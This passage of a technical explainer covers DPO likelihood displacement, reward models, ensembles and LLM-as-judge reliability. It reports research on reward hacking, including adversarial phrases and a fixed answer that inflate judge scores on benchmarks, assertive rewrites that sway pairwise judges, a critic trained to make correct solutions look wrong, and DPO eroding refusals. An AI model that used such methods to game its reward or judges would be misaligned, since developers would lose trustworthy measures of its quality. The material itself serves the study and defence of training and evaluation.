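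In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of techniques on datasets built around three realistic difficulties. They also combined several predictors, and combined unsupervised methods with training on easier, labelled questions. These combinations sometimes outperformed the other approaches, but no technique was reliable on all three difficulties.

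## Preference training that lowers the probability of the preferred answer

Preference training changes a model's weights instead of its input. Training logs can record the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately, and in many runs both probabilities fell.

### A loss that depends only on the margin

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method, DPO, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected by people or another language model. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

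Let c be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and r the same change for the rejected answer. The loss for one example is

loss = −log σ(β × (c − r))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant, often 0.1.

The formula comes from an older two-stage method. Developers first trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The ideal result of the second stage satisfies

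reward = β × (log-probability − reference log-probability) + β × log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and there are far too many answers to compute it. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. This saves DPO from computing Z, but it also removes the term that fixed the level of each reward.

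With β at 0.1, very different outcomes can have the same loss:

| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +7 | 0 | 0.403 |
| −2 | −9 | 0.403 |

The chosen answer has become about 1,100 times more likely in the second row and about seven times less likely in the third.

At every step, the loss pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal strength. This strength decreases as the margin grows. How far each log-probability moves depends on the network, as it did when the search changed an image.

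Work on preference training often calls an answer's log-probability absolute because it isn't a comparison with the rejected answer specifically, but the log-probability still depends on every other possible answer. If the chosen and rejected answers both become less probable, other answers must have become more probable.

### What training logs record

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example of preference training that lowers the probability of the preferred answer. It trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on 100 preference pairs and recorded the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.

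| Pass through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The chosen answers lost 61 points and the rejected ones 178, so the gap widened only because the rejected answers fell faster. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but chosen answers also become less probable in shorter runs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three.

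DPO can also lower the probability of preferred answers outside the training data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3-8B before and after DPO and found that chosen answers in the test set had become less probable on average.

### How similar answers pull each other down

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this phenomenon likelihood displacement and studied it in a minimal setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model said in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

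| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% to 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

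Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues call this displacement of probability benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their explanation starts from the last layer, which computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's weight vector and the model's internal activations. DPO pushes the activations in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. What the two vectors share mostly cancels out, as the feathers did in the earlier example of chickens and ducks.

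An invented example with two activations shows how "Yes" can become more likely. The first component of each vector represents negation. The activations move from (0.5, 2) to (−0.5, 3), along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never".

| Token | Vector | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 84% | 12% |
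| Never | (4, −1) | 0 | −5 | 4% | 0.01% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 11% | 88% |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown from 3 to 7. Because "Never" expresses negation more strongly than "No", the easiest way to widen the margin is to move away from negation altogether.

For longer answers, the model's activations before each token matter too. Razin and colleagues add up these activation vectors over each answer and compute

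similarity score = (dot product of the chosen and rejected sums) − (squared length of the chosen sum)

This is the earlier rule for when a target's logit must fall, with the sign reversed and activations in place of weights. A high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less probable. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can set the activations freely, so the prediction needed a test.

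They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large set of preference data, by this score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen answers fell in probability, and this order held across all five groups. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more probable, so DPO doesn't always cause displacement.

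Length could explain part of the match. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, and a long rejected answer contributes more terms to the score.

### Fewer refusals after training on refusals

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

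More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO then lowered the probability of refusing:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the loss of safety wasn't a tradeoff for it.

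To check the cause, Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, this time corrected for length, and refusal rates went up. Less training alone would explain a smaller drop but not an increase. The length correction also makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to long rejected answers. Most of the pairs they removed contained either two refusals or none, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

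### Where the lost probability goes

When DPO makes the answers in its data less likely, its loss leaves largely open where the freed probability goes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that if a model minimizes the loss, so does one that makes every answer in the data ten times less likely and distributes the freed probability among other answers in any way. The loss fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of answers in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adds that DPO does not directly raise the probability of a good answer missing from the data, so the freed probability has no particular tendency to go to good answers.

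In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. This total fell steadily under DPO, so probability was moving to answers that no one had compared.

Outputs that were already likely seem to gain the most probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches this conclusion in a theorem. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where probability concentrated on a few confident outputs while the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) reviews earlier work that named this the squeezing effect.

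This fits the theory of Razin and colleagues, which gives the factor by which each token's probability grows. The same factor adds more probability to a token that starts at 10% than to one that starts at 0.1%, so a token's gain depends on both its direction and its starting probability.

### Which explanation fits

By the end of 2024, researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training on many examples or tokens at once, and the fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. The one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues show that displacement doesn't require many examples or tokens. It also occurred when they skipped the initial fine-tuning, and when they replaced DPO with a related loss. Any of these factors can still make it worse.

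Kim and colleagues provide evidence that the number of training examples affects whether chosen answers become less probable. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more probable, as did an answer similar in meaning, and the rejected answer became less probable. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers became less probable. Their theorem, which ignores any influence of one answer on another, implies that an answer should become more probable whenever it wins more comparisons than the model predicts, so the drop must come from the influence that the theorem ignores. Kim and colleagues attribute this influence to similarities in meaning, and Razin and colleagues give a similar explanation.

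Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that chosen answers lose probability when they differ from the rejected ones by only a small edit, such as one digit in a calculation. Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking and grouping UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other. Edit distance didn't predict the drop in probability, and in nearly all groups the chosen answers became more probable. But UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so few pairs may be as close as the ones Pal and colleagues described. Yang and colleagues found some very close pairs in it, including one in which the chosen and rejected answers were both "Female."

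Another explanation is that the gradient for the rejected answer is stronger than the gradient for the preferred one. *InfoPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer's gradient becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero, which also lowers the probability of tokens that the two answers share. Cho and colleagues make a similar argument. Both rely on the slope of the logarithm, which is 1/p, where p is the probability. But a network changes probabilities through logits, and the slope with respect to a token's own logit is only 1 − p. The imbalance is therefore real but limited, with a slope near 1 for an improbable rejected token and near 0 for a preferred token that the model already expects.

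Cho and colleagues also point out that the loss can approach its minimum of zero if the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's probability. This makes displacement possible, but it applies equally to the pairs whose chosen answers became more probable. Only the similarity score has predicted which pairs' chosen answers would become less probable.

### Why some fall is expected

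*From r to Q\** (Rafailov et al., 2024) argues that preference training should be expected to make chosen answers less probable. Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The first answer's log-probability rises by 0.59 and the second's falls by 1.61, so the average change over the reference model's own answers is −0.51. Any change to the model's probabilities makes this average negative, because it equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference model and the trained model.

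Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, which makes those answers typical of what it produces. The average then applies to them, so their probability must fall. *From r to Q* reports an experiment with Pythia 2.8B that is consistent with this. With initial fine-tuning, the chosen and rejected answers both became less probable. Without it, the average showed little trend and the chosen answers stayed more probable than at the start.

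By this argument, the log probability of the preferred answer can fall without anything having gone wrong. A large fall is more worrying, because the expected fall equals the distance the model has moved from the reference. The argument also doesn't show whether the lost probability goes to good answers. *From r to Q* warns that DPO moves probability from all the data to answers the model extrapolates, which could lead to overfitting.

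Many drops in the preferred answer's probability are probably harmless in practice. When Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" dropped from 99% to 3%, other forms of the same word became more likely. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models at following instructions, which suggests that such drops are often harmless in that setting.

### Changing the loss

Most remedies either add a term for the chosen answer alone or weaken the term for the rejected answer. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. Other methods add the chosen answer's negative log-probability to the loss. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues score each answer separately. Calibrated DPO (2024) has a similar aim.

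The table applies each loss to the earlier example, where the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 and the rejected one's by 9. A negative number means that these changes still count as progress under that loss. β is 0.1 throughout, and the other settings are illustrative.

| Method | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β(c − r)) | −0.29 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | −log σ(β(c − r − λ × max(0, −c))) | +0.16 |
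| Added likelihood, α = 1 | DPO loss − α × log-probability of chosen answer | +1.71 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | −log σ(β(c − log(λ × exp(r) + 1 − λ))) | +0.07 |
| Noise-contrastive alignment | −log σ(βc) − ½ log σ(−βc) − ½ log σ(−βr) | −0.12 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | −log σ(β(c − f × r)) | −0.27 |
| SquaredPO | −log σ(β(c × exp(−c) − r × exp(−r))) | −0.69 |

DPO-Positive stopped the chosen answer's probability from falling in Cho and colleagues' Qwen experiment. But once that probability returns to its starting value, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as DPO's. In a small artificial task, the chosen answer's probability hardly rose, and some answers outside the data became more likely.

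Adding a likelihood term raises the probability of the chosen answer, but its weight α is hard to set. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the term pushes that probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and the push doesn't weaken as the margin grows. In the Qwen experiment, the term drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 100% and moved the model far from the reference. In Razin and colleagues' test on the refusal data, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering out pairs with similar answers raised refusals more.

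**Bounded-DPO**, Cho and colleagues' own proposal, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's probability with a mixture of its current and reference values, so driving it to zero helps only up to a point. With λ at 0.5, the chosen answer can't lose more than half of its original probability, provided there is only one pair and the loss falls at every step. Cho and colleagues compared the methods on following instructions (IFEval) and on school mathematics (GSM8K):

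| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Added likelihood | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO did best each time, but the margins are small and each result comes from a single run.

**Noise-contrastive alignment** gives the chosen answer a definite target. The chosen answer's part of the loss is lowest when c equals 0.693/β, or about 7 in the example. If the chosen answer falls, the upward pull on it gets stronger, while the downward pull on the rejected answer fades as that answer falls. The loss can still drop while the chosen answer loses probability, as the table shows, but training then pushes strongly to raise it again. Chen and colleagues found that this prevented the fall, and report better results than DPO in mathematics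 and coding. However, an absolute term doesn't help on every task. In their comparison, a relative version that uses the same ratings of several answers per prompt scored higher on two tests of general conversation, 7.63 against 7.52 on MT-Bench and 92.35 against 90.31 on AlpacaEval.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's term by a number f slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues proved that one training step with this change leaves the chosen answer more probable than a DPO step would whenever the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities point partly in the same direction. This condition held for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The change also makes the margin between the two answers smaller than under DPO, and lowering f strengthens both effects. They recommend a value close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench.

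**SquaredPO** comes from Pipano and colleagues, who trace displacement to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They showed that minimizing DPO's loss also solves a version of the original problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the data. The best solution to that version makes each of these answers at least 2.7 times less likely if some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high. SquaredPO therefore uses a penalty that is lowest when an answer's probability hasn't changed.

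The table makes SquaredPO look like the worst offender, but the large drop in loss helps to explain why it works. A fall of about 1.5 in the rejected answer's log-probability lowers the loss as much as a fall of 7 does under DPO, so training stops pushing much sooner. After Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 compared the results with those of the original model:

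| Passes through the data | SquaredPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling in every later pass. SquaredPO avoided DPO's deterioration, but it barely improved on the original model, winning 51% of comparisons against it. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune SquaredPO's settings, so it might do better with tuning.

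### Changing the data or the search

Filtering out similar pairs worked well for refusals, but it discards data. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the data instead. They generated new answers with the current model, used a reward model to pick the best as the chosen answers, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the model beat one trained on the original pairs 58.6% of the time. They didn't report whether this reduced displacement.

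In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind noise-contrastive alignment) keep the difficult pairs but train on them with a different method. They run DPO on pairs whose two answers differ in log-probability by more than 3 under the reference model. For the rest, which are the difficult pairs, they make 1,600 or more small random changes to the last layer's weights and test each one. A change counts as good only if, on average over a small batch, it makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, so suppressing the rejected answers isn't enough. The next update combines the results of all these tests.

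This method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.59% under ordinary DPO to 35.79%. Dropping the difficult pairs gave 32.92%, so most of the gain came from using them. Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate rose from 24.14% to 26.17%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The method also takes a lot of compute, and the experiments ran on 30 GPUs.

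## Reward models and AI judges under selection pressure

DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons. Many developers instead use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores one answer at a time, or they use an existing language model as a judge. They then select strongly for high scores, either by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one or by training a model to write answers that score well. Strong selection also favours answers that the reward model or judge overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to produce such answers.

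### What comparisons can teach a reward model

A reward model can learn from the same preference pairs as DPO. The Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into a prediction:

probability that A beats B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

where σ is again the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As with the scores for apples and oranges, only the difference counts: rewards of 5 and 3 predict that the first answer wins 88% of the time, and so do rewards of −1 and −3. The predictions also stay the same if every prompt has its own added constant:

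new reward = old reward + C(prompt)

Classifier logits have the same shift invariance, with images in place of prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, proves the invariance for reward models and warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of value.

The free constant often does no harm. In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change which answer is kept. Training methods that subtract a prompt's average reward remove the constant. Developers can also safely compare two language models by their average reward on the same prompts, since both averages contain the same constants.

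Problems arise when a developer compares rewards that have different constants. If an answer to one prompt gets a reward of 5 and an answer to another gets −1, the rewards don't show which answer is better. A developer who shows users only answers with a reward above 4 would show the better answer under the first pair of rewards but not under the second, although the two pairs give identical predictions.

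### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, in the hope that an answer which fools one won't fool the rest. A cautious developer might use the lowest score, so that an answer has to do well with every model. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the free constant makes the minimum and the median meaningless. An invented example with two reward models and two answers to one prompt shows why:

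| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 2 | B |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | B |
| Mean | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Minimum, after adding 5 to model 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean, after adding 5 to model 1 | 3.5 | 4 | B |

Adding 5 to model 1's rewards changes none of its predictions, but A now has the higher minimum, because model 2 always gives the lower score and model 1 no longer affects the result. B still has the higher mean, since the shift raises both answers' means by 2.5. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, another cautious rule, fails in the same way as the minimum.

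Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constant by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. This pushes each pair's average towards zero, so separately trained models end up with similar constants. A reward of zero still has no absolute meaning, because a pair of terrible answers and a pair of excellent ones would each average about zero.

For each of three tasks, researchers built 25 reward models of the same size from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Ensembles helped most when their members had different pretraining. In a test of best-of-n sampling on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared each selected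 summary with one from the starting model. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when the ensemble's members had different pretraining.

The ensembles still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble overrated these features, so combining their scores didn't help. Removing the free constant makes rewards comparable, but they can still be wrong. The third task used a reward for factual accuracy that has no free constant because it was trained on individually labelled texts. Training a model on this reward produced short summaries that left out numbers.

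### Measuring against a reference answer

A developer can also remove the constant by choosing a reference answer for each prompt and subtracting its reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count an answer as good if it would beat the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is the sigmoid of the difference in reward. They train on its logarithm:

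score = log σ(reward − reward of the reference answer)

The trained model is meant to produce the answers that the starting model would give, restricted to good ones, so training should multiply each answer's original probability by the probability that it is good. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to a strength of 1, ideally multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its score. The score must therefore be the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

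This score saturates, which was an obstacle in face reconstruction but is useful here. Suppose two answers beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. Training on raw rewards raises the second answer's probability about 10 times as much as the first's, while training on the new score raises it only 1.01 times as much. People would hardly notice the difference between the answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

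The new score also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Each answer's raw rewards, measured relative to the reference, add up to about 4.4. Adding the new scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which treats the two judgements as independent and gives 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other.

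Wang and colleagues used a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the reward that would beat 85% of the starting model's answers. Models trained on the new score won more comparisons than models trained on raw rewards, however far they had moved from the starting model. They also relied less on lists and on stock advice to consult a professional, which the raw rewards had encouraged.

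Neither part of the formula worked alone. Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the mathematics. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse, because it sets the same arbitrary threshold of 0 for every prompt. The helpfulness reference is still relative, so an answer that beats 85% of the starting model's answers to a prompt can still be poor if all of those answers are poor.

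### Asking people whether an answer is acceptable

The fruit exercise in *Softmax Regression* fixed the zero point by letting people choose neither option. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on data of this kind, in which labellers can reject every answer. The reward is then

reward = log(probability of choosing the answer) − log(probability of rejecting them all)

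If labellers choose an answer 60% of the time and reject all the answers 20% of the time, that answer's reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive reward means that people would accept the answer more often than not. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its developers used the label only to discard those pairs.

Without such data, best-of-n can return the least bad of many unacceptable answers. In Rho and Lee's experiments, these failures more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. One likely reason is that more candidates give a reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Their alternative generates answers in small batches and stops when one passes a threshold. If none passes, a system can decline to answer or refer the question to a person. With a strict threshold, this method reduced the failures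 by 70%. A version tuned for speed was over 22% faster on average than ordinary best-of-n.

Resampling the training data can shift a reward model's zero point, which separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Suppose labellers see two answers at a time, choosing the first 40% of the time, choosing the second 40% of the time and rejecting both 20% of the time. If a developer resamples the data to make the three outcomes equally common, every reward falls by 0.69, according to a correction formula in Rho and Lee. An answer with a true reward of 0.5 then seems unacceptable. The standard that zero represents also varies with the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a creative text that they wouldn't accept in a factual one. The sign of a reward still shows whether an answer is acceptable for its prompt, but equal rewards on two prompts needn't mean equal quality.

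*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds labels that record whether an answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, and it models perceived quality as a normal distribution. The two labels determine the level and scale of the rewards, which comparisons alone cannot. For example, if 84% of ratings exceed a threshold of 0 and 50% exceed a threshold of 1, the distribution has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. This calculation assumes that raters apply the thresholds consistently.

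### Inflating a pointwise score

An AI judge can grade one answer on its own (pointwise scoring) or choose between two (pairwise scoring). A bad answer can do well because something in it inflates its grade, because the judge prefers it for a difference unrelated to quality, or because the other answer looks worse. Researchers have observed all three, but the evidence for the third comes mostly from settings other than ordinary pairwise judging.

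In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for four-word phrases that would improve a judge's assessment of any text they were added to. They ran separate searches for pointwise and pairwise scoring, using FlanT5-xl, a small language model, as the judge. The texts were machine-written summaries and conversational replies.

| Quality judged | Grade out of 5, before and after | Chance of winning, before and after |
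|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 to 4.74 | 50.0% to 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 to 4.35 | 50.0% to 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 to 4.63 | 50.0% to 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 to 4.32 | 50.0% to 54.1% |

Grades and chances of winning are on different scales, so Raina and colleagues also compared how the altered texts ranked. Nearly every altered text ranked first under pointwise scoring, while pairwise scoring was much less affected. Some of the phrases used against pointwise scoring also worked on larger judges, including GPT-3.5, though less reliably on the summaries.

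Their explanation is that a pointwise phrase only has to move a text into a region where the judge gives high grades by mistake, while a pairwise phrase has to work against any text the judge might compare it with. This protection requires more judgements, since comparing 16 summaries in both orders takes 240 instead of the 16 needed to grade each one separately. The result covers only one simple kind of search, and a stronger one might succeed against both formats.

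Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that pairwise scoring can fail badly too. They submitted one fixed answer, unrelated to any of the questions, to three benchmarks that used a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Format | Fixed answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Pairwise | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Pairwise | 83.0% | 82.6% |
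| MT-Bench | Pointwise, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length. Ordinary persuasive text won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so persuasive wording alone wasn't enough to win, but a carefully built answer succeeded in both formats. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a broader study, also found judges vulnerable in both formats. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions had a large effect.

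Pointwise scores can become inflated without a deliberate attack. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. This judge saw one solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could compare the reward with actual accuracy. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers.

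### Winning on an irrelevant difference

A comparison between two answers depends only on how they differ. If they are equally good, the only differences are unrelated to quality, and a judge that has to pick a winner will choose based on those differences.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases under pointwise grading. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

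Another of their tests used pairs of answers that both followed all the formatting instructions, which a program could check. Pointwise judges gave the two answers equal grades in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

This reluctance to declare ties probably explains some of the switches, because a small change can reverse a close decision. A neutral rewording would be a useful control, since any edit might reverse some decisions. But the same pattern appeared when one answer was clearly worse because it broke the instructions. When Tripathi and colleagues made that answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply and pointwise accuracy hardly changed. When they made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models moved well up a pairwise leaderboard and shifted less on the pointwise one.

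*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that the better format depends on the answers being judged. The study used 1,131 human judgements on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, and 319 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks better. The table gives the percentage of judgements that matched the human choice.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, pointwise | Deceptive pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
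|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35 | 36.05 | 51.55 | 60.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.05 | 68.03 | 61.72 | 67.20 |
| GPT-4 | 82.76 | 77.74 | 54.64 | 67.90 |
| GPT-4o | 87.77 | 85.89 | 52.29 | 69.41 |

Random guessing would get half of the deceptive pairs right, so GPT-3.5's 36% accuracy shows that it was systematically biased toward the attractive answer. Pointwise scoring's advantage on these pairs shrinks from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so the bias may be weaker in stronger judges.

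Pairwise scoring may have done better on ordinary pairs partly because of how Jeong and colleagues obtained the grades. For the deceptive pairs, they averaged the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probabilities, which produces fine-grained scores. For the ordinary pairs, they used the single grade that the judge wrote, so ties were probably common, and a tie is wrong whenever people preferred one answer.

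They also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise decisions. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. They therefore had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised accuracy on deceptive pairs from 36.05% to 54.23% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.03% to 78.06% for GPT-4o mini, but lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on ordinary pairs by about three points. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that its judges, which seemed to change their criteria from one pair to the next, became much more consistent when they wrote a list of criteria once per question and used it for every pair.

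These results are compatible with those of Raina and colleagues because the manipulations differ. Their phrases exploit errors in how a judge grades unusual text, whereas a confident tone is a normal feature of good writing. It adds little to a grade but stands out when a judge compares two otherwise similar answers.

Reward models can learn the same bias from people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a consistent preference for familiar formats or short answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The learned reward then includes this preference, and ranks a worse answer first whenever its format or length counts for more than the difference in quality. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons can't reveal the bias if the same people supplied those comparisons.

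### Winning because the opponent looks worse

Rival suppression has a direct counterpart in judging, where an answer wins because the judge scores its opponent lower. In the simplest case, the opponent is actually worse. An answer with a Bradley–Terry reward of 1 wins 73% of comparisons against an opponent with a reward of 0, but only 27% against one with a reward of 2. In Rho and Lee's experiments, unacceptable answers won best-of-n by beating other candidates, so this kind of failure does occur.

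A model can also learn to make good work look bad. To reduce reward hacking in their mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model as a generator, which wrote solutions, and as a critic, which argued that they were wrong. The judge read both the solution and the critique before deciding. The critic's reward was 1 minus the generator's, so it gained only by lowering the judge's assessment of the solution. In early runs, the critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The model initially solved nearly two thirds of the problems, so the critic must have persuaded the judge to reject many correct solutions.

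Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%. The judge still answers an absolute question, whether the solution is correct, but the critic supplies evidence against the solution.

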